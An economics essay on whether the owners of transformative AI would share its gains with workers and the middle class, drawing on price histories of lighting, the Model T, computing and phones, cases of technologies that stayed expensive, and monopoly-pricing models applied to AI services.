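# Would the owners of transformative AI share its benefits with workers and the middle class? The evidence from earlier expensive technologies

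## What it would mean for AI's owners to share

Many goods that only rich people could afford at first, such as mobile phones, later became ordinary household possessions. Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to follow the same course. Others think AI is different because a single company or government might control the best of it, and because it might do the work that most people rely on for money to buy things.

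Ting and Kurzweil (2014), in *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity*, debated an early version of this question by letter. (The singularity is a supposed future point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence.) Joseph Ting, a health researcher in Australia, feared that the rich would buy technological enhancements of body and mind and leave everyone else behind. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, replied that only the wealthy could afford mobile phones fifteen years earlier, and that the world now had about six billion of them. He argued that a technology is expensive while it works badly and almost free by the time it works well. Ting accepted the point about phones but said that lower prices had not closed the gap in quality between the latest iPhone and a handset that cannot connect to the internet. Both men wrote about what people can buy,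 and neither discussed what would happen to people's pay.

### Owners, surplus and cost

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do for pay. AGI would very probably be transformative, though AI could transform the economy even if it still failed at much of what people do.

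The owners are those who legally control AI systems and the computers they run on, or who hold shares or voting control in the companies that do. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of the large models that other companies build their products on. A government that built or seized such systems would also be an owner.

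AI's owners could share the surplus, which is the value a product creates above its cost. Suppose a customer would pay up to $100 for an AI system to prepare a tax return, and the computing costs $1, leaving a surplus of $99. At a price of $20, the customer keeps $80 of the surplus and the seller keeps $19, while at a price of $90, the customer keeps $10 and the seller keeps $89. The $1 is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. It excludes the far larger cost of building the model, which the seller has to recover from the gap between price and marginal cost.

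Owners share, in this sense, whenever part of the surplus reaches people who own no AI, whether or not the owners intend it. A company that cuts its price to beat a rival is sharing, and so is one that gives money away.

### Five channels

Lower prices are the channel Kurzweil had in mind. People pay less for AI itself, and less for whatever companies make with its help.

A second channel is higher wages. In a 2023 essay for the venture capital firm a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen gave the textbook argument that a worker with better technology produces more, so the employer must pay for the extra output or lose the worker to a competitor who will. This assumes that the technology leaves the worker something to do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was less sure of the effect on pay in *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), a seminar transcript from the AI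 policy research organisation GovAI. He expected the price of intelligence to "come way down", with "enormous implications for the wages for cognitive labour". The price of intelligence affects those wages because people who do mental work are paid for their intelligence.

People can also receive some of the seller's share of the surplus by owning part of the companies, directly or through a pension, but many do not. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that 42% of Americans held no stock at all in 2022, and that much of the new AI wealth was arising in private companies whose shares only large investors could buy. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, usually a home, and Trammell expects an ordinary house to gain little value from automation.

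Taxes and transfers let the state take part of the owners' gains and pay it out. At the GovAI seminar, the tax economist William Gale favoured some combination of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and wage subsidies. Altman's proposal, under the slogan "Make everybody an owner", would use a tax to distribute shares as well as cash. A public wealth fund, which holds shares or other assets for citizens and may pay them dividends, is likewise part shareholding and part transfer. Governments can also transfer things other than money. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, wants public funding to put AI within every American's reach.

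The last form of sharing is voluntary giving. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped to pool $500 million in June 2026 for a programme to retrain workers, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026). A company can also give away a model by publishing its files so that anyone with the hardware can run it, although the company may do this mainly to win users from a rival.

Some of these channels, such as lower prices and Frazier's proposal, give people access to AI, meaning the ability to use it at a price they can pay. Wages, dividends and cash transfers give people income, which they can spend on other things, such as rent. A person can easily gain access and lose income. Suppose a ride-hailing driver earns $40,000 a year and spends $1,500 of it on taxis. Driverless cars cut fares by 80%, which saves the driver $1,200 on the same journeys. But the driver also loses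 their job to them, and their next one pays $30,000. The driver is then $8,800 a year worse off, while a nurse who takes as many taxis is $1,200 better off. Gale argued that if driverless cars arrived overnight, the loss of every driver's job would be very disruptive, whereas over many years drivers would move into other work.

### The affordability argument

The case for expecting AI to spread as phones did needs five premises.

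1. Demand is wide: most people would want AI if they could afford it.
2. The cost of supplying a unit falls.
3. Sellers gain by reaching more buyers.
4. Competition makes sellers pass their savings on.
5. Buyers still have incomes.

Queen Elizabeth I owned silk stockings, and the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that capitalism's typical achievement was to bring them within reach of factory girls "in return for steadily decreasing amounts of effort". A rich person with servants and plenty of candles gains little from electric light. Cheap cloth, boots and cars matter most to people who previously went without. The rich also spend a growing part of their money on personal services and handmade goods, whose prices rise with wages. So even if every class kept the same share of money income, lower-income groups would get a growing share of what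 that income buys.

That "if" matters a great deal. Schumpeter believed that wages and salaries had kept a roughly constant share of national income over the long run, and saw no reason for this to change while capitalism was left to itself. On that view the factory girl would still have her wage, though Schumpeter did not think she would have it every year. New industries at first bring "disturbance, losses and unemployment", and faster advances cause more severe upheaval. Schumpeter relied on transfers to support people out of work. If growth continued at its old pace for fifty years from 1928, he argued, the United States could support 16 million unemployed people and dependants for $16 billion a year, out of a national income of around $200 billion, with little strain.

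Hayek (1960), in *The Common Sense of Progress*, the third chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty*, explained that the rich get new goods first because producers can initially make them only in small quantities and at great expense. Producers learn to make a good more cheaply by making it for the few who can pay. The spending of the rich therefore covers the cost of experiments that later benefit poorer people, though the rich don't intend this. Hayek compared them to scouts who find the goal before anyone builds the road. The relatively poor could buy cars and refrigerators in 1960 because richer people had once bought them as luxuries. Hayek thought that producers later turn to the mass of buyers, when serving the rich is no longer the main source of large profits.

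Hayek attached conditions and limits to his argument. He wrote that knowledge, once someone has it, is free for all to use, though he added in an aside that people can make it "artificially scarce by patents of monopoly". He thought the steps between rich and poor should be more or less continuous. If the first people to get ahead used political power to hold everyone else back, he thought the result would be as bad as enforced equality. He also accepted that some amenities, above all personal services, never become cheap for everyone.

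Andreessen applied the argument to AI and put it in terms of greed. He argued that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone on Earth, the largest possible market. His model was Elon Musk's 2006 plan for the carmaker Tesla to sell an expensive sports car, use the money to build an affordable car, and then build a cheaper one still. Musk would not have grown richer by making cars only for himself. On this view, AI companies will compete until their customers hold most of the value, "assuming they have to function in a free market". Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he states the argument more than he tests it. A witness made a similar argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, saying that selling only to an elite would not make profits and citing cars, radio and mobile phones. The witness expected well-paid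 office workers to get AI first because it costs so much to develop.

### The argument from sole control

The opposing argument starts from a different picture of the market.

1. One firm or one state reaches transformative AI first.
2. Its rivals cannot catch up.
3. It gains more by rationing AI, or by keeping it, than by selling it widely.
4. It no longer needs workers.

A current version comes from an engineer at DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for others to run. In *我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天* (Huxiu, 2026), roughly "I had to bury my talent in yesterday", the engineer, who writes by hand the low-level code that makes AI models run fast, expects AI to do this equally well within six months to a year. The engineer describes two possible futures. In one, abundance raises everyone's standard of living. In the other, a few technology companies control most resources, a tiny minority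 uses the most advanced AI, and most people make do with much weaker versions. People would then need the strongest AI to rise in society, but only those already at the top would have it.

The columnist Zhang Shizhi answered in Caixin's *AI价格暴跌，技术不会成为少数人的特权* (2026), whose title means "AI prices are plunging; technology will not become the privilege of a few". Zhang doubted that people need the very best AI to improve their lives, or that a technical gap today must become a class barrier later. Zhang argued that ordinary people will have a way in so long as free competition keeps lowering the cost of entry. The engineer stays at DeepSeek in the hope that cheap, open models will prevent the bad outcome, so both writers think the result depends on whether anyone can hold the lead alone.

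The premise about rationing contradicts Andreessen. One person can drive only so many cars, so a carmaker has little use for its own output. An owner of AGI might have much more use for it. A firm could use it to run its own laboratories and trading desks, and a state might value a military lead more than any revenue. A firm that kept its AGI to itself would still have to sell something, and its customers might gain from cheaper medicines or software without using the AI that designed them.

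Trammell's essay explains the premise about workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners add tools, each extra tool earns less and labour becomes more valuable. This limit doesn't apply to machines that need no workers, so owners can keep adding them, and the owners' share of all income rises towards 100%.

The first three premises of the sole-control argument are about access to AI, and if any of them is false, AI may well reach ordinary buyers. The premise about workers is about income, and it could be true even if the others were false. Competing companies could sell excellent AI very cheaply to people whom the same AI had put out of work. In that case, every premise of the affordability argument except the last would be true.

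### Which evidence bears on which premise

Price and adoption records for earlier goods bear on the premises about demand and unit cost, as do current measurements of AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. That figure is for a fixed level of ability, not the best AI available, and it does not show who keeps the saving.

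If competition passes savings on to customers, prices should fall while sellers compete. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38% since August 1 and Anthropic's 22%, though Anthropic had charged nearly double OpenAI's price all year. These cuts fit the prediction, but they are little evidence of what either company would charge if the other disappeared. Better evidence on that comes from economic theory about sole sellers and from cases in which one firm or state controlled an important technology, including whom it supplied, on what terms, and how long its lead lasted.

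Some people also have better access than others, as Ting saw with phones. Wheeler (2026), in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone will not close the gap. (A token is the small unit of text by which companies meter and bill AI use.) Frazier gives the example of the courtroom, where landlords hire lawyers, tenants mostly do not, and landlords win. If both sides had AI, the side with more or better AI might still win. Measuring this gap therefore requires data on who uses which models and how heavily, not just on how many people use AI.

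Price histories are nearly useless for testing the premise about incomes. The mobile phone did not take away the wages of most people who bought one, so its spread cannot show what happens when a product does. Records of wages and of the labour share (the part of national income paid for work) are more relevant. But past machines left plenty of tasks that only people could do, so we have to rely on theory for the case in which AI leaves few. Shareholding depends on who owns what, transfers depend on what governments enact, and gifts depend on whether owners keep their promises once doing so becomes expensive.

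## How expensive technologies became cheap, and which did not

### Light, cars and computers

Artificial light has one of the longest price records of any household good. In 1996 the economist William Nordhaus estimated how long people in different periods had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what an old 60-watt bulb gives off in 70 minutes. According to HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, Palaeolithic people needed 58 hours, most of them spent gathering wood for a fire. The figure fell to 5.4 hours by 1800, about 13 minutes by 1900, and less than half a second by 1992.

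Nordhaus priced light rather than lamps because a bulb may cost more than a candle but give far cheaper light. But a price in hours of work falls both when light gets cheaper and when pay rises. British records make it possible to separate the two. The economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson calculated the inflation-adjusted price of light from the cost of fuel and equipment and the efficiency of each kind of lamp. On their figures, which appear in Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, a million lumen-hours cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in 2000 prices.

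Most of that fall came from more efficient lighting rather than cheaper fuel. Between 1300 and 2000, energy became 10 times cheaper while lighting became nearly 1,400 times more efficient, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*. Candles became only about three times more efficient between 1700 and 1900. The large gains came when people switched from candles to gas, and then to electricity.

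Cars fell in price much less than light did, but their history shows more clearly how a luxury reaches the middle class. *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025) reports that more than half the cars sold in the United States in 1908 cost over $1,375, at a time when a factory worker earned about $518 a year. There was one car for every 300 Americans. Ford introduced the Model T that autumn at $825 to $1,000 (*Unplanned Obsolescence*, Invention & Technology). Adjusted for inflation, its price halved between 1909 and 1915 and again by 1921. Car ownership in the country rose from fewer than 50 per 10,000 people in 1910 to more than 1,800 in 1930.

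Eli and colleagues compared car registrations across states to find out whether the Model T had brought in new buyers or just taken sales from other cars. In 1909 a state with 1% more income per head had well over 1% more cars. By 1919 the difference was well under 1%, and the states with the most cars per head were South Dakota, Nebraska and Iowa. Car ownership had grown at a similar pace in rural and urban states until the Model T appeared. Between 1908 and 1915, cars per head grew by 2,050% in the most rural quarter of states and by 840% in the least rural. Farmers who had thought of the car as a rich man's toy were evidently buying one. Roads, dealers and car loans were spreading in the same years, partly because there were more cars, and Eli and colleagues credit the Model T with only some of the change.

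The cheap car was also plainer. Buyers could not get an electric starter before 1919, and from 1914 to 1925 the car came only in black. Most carmakers went on designing for affluent customers, and the mass market opened when one firm designed a car for it. This differs from Hayek's account, in which producers learn by serving the rich and later turn to everyone else.

Foreigners benefited much less from the same car. In newspaper advertisements from 1914 and 1922, its price was roughly 20% to 150% higher outside the United States. Tariffs added to the price, and Ford had trouble making the car cheaply anywhere but Detroit. In 1919 Manitoba had 524 cars per 10,000 people, while North Dakota, just across the border, had 1,261.

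Computing had the steepest fall in cost. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compares the price and speed of 253 devices, using hand calculation as the benchmark. The cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with nearly all of the fall coming after about 1944. It fell by around 31% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by around 47% a year after that.

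Nordhaus warned that the figures before 1945 could contain large errors. He also thought the true fall in the cost of computing was, if anything, larger than he estimated, because an adding machine could not, at any price, do most of what a modern computer does. The cost has kept falling, though Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

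Mobile phones benefited from these gains. Motorola's DynaTAC, the first handheld phone on general sale, cost $3,995 in the early 1980s, or more than $10,000 in today's money. Its battery lasted about half an hour of talking. A basic phone that does far more now costs less than $50.

### Why costs fell

Scale is part of the explanation. A $10 million set of machine tools adds $1,000 to the cost of each car if a factory makes 10,000 cars, but only $10 if it makes a million. Large output also justifies methods that a small workshop could not afford. Before Ford installed a moving assembly line in 1913, assembling a Model T chassis took 12.5 hours of labour. By December it took 2 hours and 38 minutes. In 1914 Ford made about 20 cars per employee, while the rest of the American industry made about four.

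Producers also get better at making things by making them. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, described the pattern in aircraft assembly: the fourth plane took 80% as much labour as the second, the eighth took 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth took 80% as much as the fiftieth. Economists write this learning curve as

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), with b = −log₂(1 − r)

where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and r is the fraction by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. When r is 20%, b is about 0.32. Ten doublings take a producer from the first unit to the 1,024th, and the cost falls to 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 11% of where it began. A product that cost $100,000 would then cost about $10,700. Ten more doublings would bring it down to about $1,150, but the producer would have to make a million units to get there.

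The Model T fits the curve fairly well. Ford made 10,660 of them in the first year and built its five-millionth car in 1921, by which time total production had doubled nearly nine times. The price after inflation had fallen to about a quarter of its 1909 level, a drop of roughly 14% per doubling.

Mechanical calculators fit the learning curve badly. By Nordhaus's count, makers had produced about 8,200 by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, nearly seven doublings. If cost fell 20% with each doubling, it should have dropped by almost four-fifths. Yet the typical cost of computing in 1900–39 was only about a third lower than in the late nineteenth century. Computing became much cheaper only with electronics, just as light did only with gas and electricity. A learning curve describes how one way of making something improves, and can't be used to predict when a better way will appear.

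A smooth curve does not prove that experience made a technology cheaper, because scientific knowledge and the quality of materials also improve over time as cumulative output rises. Causation can also run the other way, since lower prices raise sales and therefore output. A forecaster who attributes the whole fall in price to learning will expect too much from simply making more.

None of this obliges a producer to lower its price, so most of the affordability argument depends on competition. Yet Ford kept cutting the price of the Model T when it had little competition among cheap cars. Around 1913 the Model T made up 96% of cars sold for under $600, and Chevrolet could not roughly match Ford's unit costs until 1926 or 1927. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, later wrote of Henry Ford that it would have been "suicidal to compete with him head on". Millions of people who could not buy a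 car at $800 would buy one at $400, and Ford's unit costs fell as it served them. This supports the premise that sellers gain by reaching more buyers, at least when they have little other use for the product, but it is weaker evidence on whether competition is necessary for prices to fall.

### How long the spread took

In its 1996 annual report, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas counted the years from each product's invention until a quarter of Americans had it. Electricity in the home took 46 years, the telephone 35, the car 55, radio 22, television 26, the personal computer about 15 and the mobile phone 13.

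Technologies probably do spread ever faster, but figures like these, often cited as proof, are weaker evidence than they look. The Dallas bank counted mobile phones from 1983, when the first commercial service opened in the United States. Counting from 1973, when engineers demonstrated a handheld phone, gives 23 years, about the same as for radio. The choice of products matters too. The bank's list also included the video recorder, at 34 years, and the microwave oven, at 30, both slower than television despite coming a generation later. Leaving out those two and the car makes the acceleration look much smoother.

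The international evidence is better because it covers more technologies and applies the same method to each. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, and adopted newer ones sooner. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 139 countries and 25 technologies, from the spinning machines of 1779 to the internet. The average lag across all technologies was 42 years, with a range from 130 years for spinning machines to six for the internet.

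Comin and Mestieri's method separates two ways in which a country can be behind. On a graph of telephone use over time, a country's curve lies further to the right if telephones arrived late, and levels off lower if the country goes on using few of them. They call the sideways gap the adoption lag and the vertical gap the intensity of use, and they adjust for the fact that poorer economies buy less of everything.

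Newer technologies reached non-Western countries with less delay, but those countries used them less intensively, relative to the West, than they had used older ones. The trend lines put non-Western countries about 42 years behind Western ones in adopting a technology invented in 1820, and about four years behind for one invented in 1980. Non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and the trend implies about 33% for one from 1920.

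### Having a technology and using it

Kurzweil's figure of six billion mobile phones measures possession, which can hide very large differences in use. British households had artificial light in both 1700 and 2000, so a measure of whether people had light would show no change between those dates. Yet light use per person rose 37,000-fold over the period, according to Visualizing Energy.

Adoption also varies widely between countries. For a typical technology, it varies about five times as much as income per person does, according to *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito. The paper also found that countries catch up with one another over time, and faster for technologies developed since 1925. This is compatible with the widening gap that Comin and Mestieri describe, because countries may converge in their use of each technology as it ages while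 each new one opens a wider gap than the last.

Newer digital technologies might have broken the pattern. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, updated the data to cover 31 technologies and reported that developing countries were closing the gap in intensity of use for those invented after 1990. For 4G mobile networks, it estimated that intensity of use in developing countries was 135% of the level in advanced economies.

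That result deserves caution because the only technologies in the post-1990 group are 2G, 3G and 4G networks, and the data for them count people who live within range of a signal, even if they don't own a phone. The networks are a real achievement, since people can't use a service that doesn't reach them, but coverage is only an upper limit on use. Where the same study measures things closer to actual use, the old gap remains. Developing countries' intensity is about 43% of the advanced level for mobile phones, 44% for the internet and 50% for personal computers.

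### Technologies that stayed expensive

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, never became cheap. In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest fare on the route. Britain and France built only 20 aircraft, including prototypes, so they had to spread the development cost over very few units. Production experience could not lower costs much either. If the cost of each aircraft falls 20% every time total production doubles, the twentieth still costs about 38% as much as the first. Concorde also burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land. High fares limited the number of passengers, so airlines ordered few aircraft, and the small production run kept fares high.

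Small private planes became more expensive even though many people bought them. Cessna has built more than 44,000 of its four-seat 172, the most-produced aircraft in history. A new one cost about $9,000 in 1956, a little over $100,000 in today's money, and now costs more than $400,000, though with much better instruments. American firms delivered about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Manufacturers that sell so few planes must recover the costs of certification, lawsuits and hand assembly from a small number of buyers. Scheduled airlines did make flying affordable, because a couple of hundred passengers split the cost of the aircraft and crew. Private jet owners pay to avoid sharing, so private jets cannot become cheap in the same way.

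Services that use a lot of skilled labour are a much bigger exception. Hayek had made the same exception for personal services, and the economist William Baumol explained the mechanism in the 1960s. When factories become more productive, they can pay higher wages, and hospitals and schools must then raise theirs to keep staff. If a nurse still looks after the same number of patients, each patient's care costs more. Between 2000 and 2022, the price of hospital services in the United States roughly tripled, while overall consumer prices rose by about three-quarters and television prices, adjusted for quality, fell by more than 90%.

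AI might end this exception, since AGI would by definition do most skilled mental work. Legal advice or diagnosis could then become cheap, as computing did. But the high price of these services consists largely of the salaries of the people who provide them, so those people would lose income as the price fell.

Electricity was slow to reach farms for a different reason. By the mid-1930s about 90% of American city homes had electricity but only about 10% of farms did, although the cost of generating it had been falling for decades. The wires were the expensive part, because a mile of line might serve a hundred households in a city but only three in farm country. Private utilities often asked farmers to pay for the line themselves, at up to $2,000 a mile, which few could afford.

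In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money at low interest, mostly to cooperatives that farmers owned. Its engineers standardised the design of the lines and brought the cost below $1,000 a mile. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and more than three-quarters by 1950. Private utilities also extended their lines in those years, sometimes to keep a cooperative out, so public lending was not responsible for every connection. Still, the cooperatives repaid nearly all of their loans. Farmers had been willing to pay for electricity over time, but the market had not offered them terms they could afford, so they benefited from its falling cost only after someone else had financed the lines to their farms.

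### The trouble with lists of successes

The usual argument that expensive technologies become cheap relies on examples that did, such as phones, cars, refrigerators and televisions. This sample is biased because people choose the examples by looking around an ordinary home for things that were once luxuries, which leaves out technologies that stayed expensive.

Suppose that 100 technologies begin as luxuries and 30 become cheap. Someone who draws examples from ordinary shops will find only technologies that became cheap, and the same would be true if 5 or 90 had done so. These examples show that luxuries can become cheap, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

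A fairer test would start with what people could have known at the time. Eli and colleagues note that cars in 1909 were like yachts today in number and in how their owners used them. A sceptic in 1909 could reasonably have classed cars with yachts, yet cars became a mass-market good within ten years, while yachts still have not.

Academic data sets reduce the problem but do not remove it. Comin and Mestieri started with a database of 104 technologies and kept the 25 that had broad coverage of rich and poor countries and a record of their early spread. They assumed that these 25 were representative of everything invented in the period, but a technology that never left a few rich countries was unlikely to be included. Their average lag is therefore best read as the delay for technologies that did spread, and the figure for all inventions would be longer.

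The failures suggest what the successes had in common. Light, cars and computers came from processes that could turn out huge numbers of near-identical units, and little of the cost was a person's time or a long wire to a single house. AI software looks more like these than like Concorde. It needs expensive chips and electricity, but one trained model can serve millions of people. That is a better reason than the list of phones and refrigerators to expect the cost of a given level of AI to keep falling.

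### Lost pay and unsold products

Price records show what a thing costs and, with more effort, how much of it people use, but using them means assuming that buyers have incomes. This assumption is explicit in Nordhaus's measure, which gives prices in hours of work and so is meaningless for people whose work no one will pay for.

When incomes fall, households can give up a technology they already have, as many did during the Depression. According to the US Census Bureau's historical statistics, about 42% of American households had a telephone in 1929 and 31% in 1933, and ownership did not recover until the early 1940s. Telephones worked as well as before, but families with less money gave them up. Radio ownership rose over the same decade, from about 40% of households in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940. Sets had become much cheaper, and radio owners had no monthly bill like the one telephone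 customers paid to a monopoly. A cheap enough good can therefore spread during a slump, even though the people who own it may still be poor.

Price records begin only when someone offers a product for sale. All 25 of Comin and Mestieri's technologies were things that a firm, hospital or household could buy or hire. A hedge fund's trading software may be worth billions of dollars but appear in no price series, because the fund makes more by using the software than it could by selling it.

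## What a sole seller of AI would charge, and when it would not sell

The sole owner of a powerful AI system would have to decide whether to sell it and at what price, like the hedge fund with its trading software.

### One seller and three groups of buyers

Suppose one company sells an AI service by the month. Ten businesses would each pay up to $1,000 for it, a hundred professionals would each pay up to $100, and a thousand households would each pay up to $12. Each customer costs $5 to serve. If they all use the service, the surplus is $26,450 a month, with $9,950 from the businesses, $9,500 from the professionals and $7,000 from the households.

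| Price | Customers | Seller's profit | Surplus buyers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | $9,950 | $0 |
| $100 | 110 | $10,450 | $9,000 |
| $12 | 1,110 | $7,770 | $18,680 |
| A separate price for each group | 1,110 | $26,450 | $0 |
| $5, under competition | 1,110 | $0 | $26,450 |

A company that has to charge everyone the same price makes the most profit by charging $100. Cutting the price to $12 would add $7,000 in profit from the households, but it would lose $88 a month from each of the 110 customers who were paying $100, or $9,680 in all. So the company doesn't sell to the households, even though each would pay more than twice what it costs to serve them.

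Andreessen's claim that an owner makes the most money by selling to everyone is therefore true only in some markets. With 1,383 households instead of 1,000, the company would earn slightly more at $12 than at $100. Ford could likewise earn more by lowering the Model T's price, because millions of people would buy one at slightly less than the old price.

Economists summarise the trade-off in Lerner's rule, which Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, apply to a company with a monopoly over AI that can do human work:

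(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

Here P is the price, MC is the marginal cost, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the marginal cost is $5 and ε is 2, the most profitable price is $10. If customers have fewer alternatives and ε is 1.25, the most profitable price is $25.

Customers can hire a person instead of buying AI that replaces labour, so workers are the monopolist's remaining competitors, and it can charge more as they leave the occupation. In a simple version of Lehr and Restrepo's model, ε equals the elasticity of demand for the occupation's work divided by the share of that work that AI does. If that elasticity is 2 and AI does half the work, ε is 4 and the price is $6.67. Once people have left the occupation and AI does all the work, ε falls to 2 and the price rises to $10.

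A high price also slows the replacement of workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a monopolist that sells less AI than competing firms would, so the wages of replaceable workers fall by less, but the economy also produces less. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes a case of "double harm" to workers. Once AI has completely taken over a task, a somewhat higher price for AI does not bring the jobs back, but it does make goods more expensive for the people who lost those jobs. The paper assumes that a country imports its AI, so the monopolist's profit goes abroad, which fairly describes most countries but not the United States.

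An owner might also charge less than it could. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 in Lerner's rule with a number that is lower the more the company values its customers' welfare. If that number is 0.5, the $10 price in the earlier example falls to $6.67. They calculated prices for AI that could do each of 525 jobs at half the cost of a worker, and concluded that a company that cares about welfare should price closer to marginal cost, except perhaps at the very start, when workers have had no time to adjust. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. The calculation shows what a well-meaning owner should do, and is not evidence that a profit-seeking owner would do it.

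### Charging each group what it will pay

The company would earn much more if it could charge the businesses $1,000, the professionals $100 and the households $12. This is complete price discrimination. All 1,110 customers would use the AI, as they would under competition, but the company would take the entire $26,450 and no customer would be better off than without the service. The number of people who use AI therefore cannot show, by itself, whether its owners are sharing the gains.

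No seller can discriminate this well, because it doesn't know what each customer would pay. In the model in *Cold-Start Pricing of LLM Services under Two-Sided Learning* (2026), the seller learns from each purchase or refusal only whether the customer valued the service above or below its price. That value also changes as customers learn what the AI can do for them, so the seller's information goes out of date.

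Sellers can partly do this by offering a menu of prices and letting customers choose. One standard method, according to *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026), is the two-part tariff, which combines a fixed fee for access with a charge for each unit of use. Heavy users then pay more without the seller identifying them in advance. Athey and Scott Morton find that an AI monopolist would typically use both fees, and that if a regulator capped one, the company would recover much of the lost revenue through the other.

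The company could also sell a weaker version. Suppose this version also costs $5 to supply and is worth $12 to a household, $40 to a professional and $600 to a business. The company sells it at $12. A professional would gain $28 by buying it, so to stop professionals from switching, the company has to cut the price of the full version from $100 to $72, for businesses as well as professionals. Its profit still rises from $10,450 to $14,370, because households now buy the weaker version.

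But the company would not want the cheap version to be too good. If that version were worth $90 to a professional, the company could charge no more than $22 for the full version, and its profit would fall to $8,870. It would earn more by withdrawing the cheap version or making it worse, even if the better one cost no more to supply. Ordinary pricing could therefore leave most people with much weaker AI, as the DeepSeek engineer fears, even if the owner refused no one service.

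### When computing power is scarce

Competition moves the surplus to the buyers. If several companies offer the same service and any of them charges more than $5, a rival can take its customers by charging a little less. The price falls to $5, all 1,110 customers buy, and they keep the whole $26,450.

That result depends on having enough computers. Suppose the competing companies can serve only 110 customers in total. At $5, ten times that many people want the service, so the companies raise the price above $12, where the households drop out. If the companies could serve only 109 customers, the professionals would bid against one another and the price would reach $100. If they could serve 111, they would need a household to fill the last place, and the price would drop to $12.

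Scarcity can thus exclude the same thousand households as a monopolist would, although the customers who are served may pay much less than the monopolist's $100. Breaking up a company would not help the excluded households in this case, because serving them takes more chips and power stations. Some of the money may also go to a chipmaker rather than to the AI companies. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described fierce competition among the companies that build AI models, but cited an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for the data-centre chips that run them. When customers outbid one another for AI and AI companies outbid one another for chips, the chipmaker can collect much of the surplus.

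### Selling once or renting by the month

All of these customers pay monthly. A company that sold permanent copies instead might have much less power over price, as Coase argued in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972). His example, according to VoxEU, was a single owner of all the land in the United States.

Suppose the company sells copies that last forever, and that the earlier figures are what a copy is worth to each buyer. It sells 110 copies at $100. A thousand households would pay $12 for a copy that costs the company $5, so it then cuts the price and earns another $7,000. But the professionals and businesses expect the cut, so they wait. If the company can change its price every day, they lose almost nothing by waiting, and hardly anyone pays more than $12 even on the first day. Its profit is $7,770, instead of the $10,450 it would make by selling only at $100. According to the Coase conjecture,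 if there were other buyers at every valuation down to $5, the price would fall to $5, as though the company had competitors.

*Durable-Goods Monopolists* (Bulow, 1982) analyses how a monopolist can escape the problem by renting. A company that sells outright already has its customers' $100 payments, so a later price cut costs it nothing. A company that rents must collect the payment again each month, and a cut to $12 would cost it $9,680 a month. Customers therefore don't expect a cut and have no reason to wait for one.

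AI subscriptions and metered use, in which the customer pays for each token, are both rentals because the model stays on the seller's computers. The Coase conjecture would therefore give little reason to expect a company without rivals to lower its price.

The Coase conjecture fits AI only loosely, mainly because companies replace their models so quickly. A permanent copy of a model that will be out of date in a year is worth little more than a year's rent, and the buyer will soon want the next one. Selling copies would therefore give a company some of the advantages of renting, much as *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture* argues for durable goods that wear out. People who put off buying AI today may also be waiting for the cost of computing to fall, which would happen with or without a monopoly.

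Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, showed that Coase's result also holds only if the cost of each extra unit is constant. If serving more people at once raises costs, as it would when chips are scarce, the monopolist spreads out its sales and the price falls slowly.

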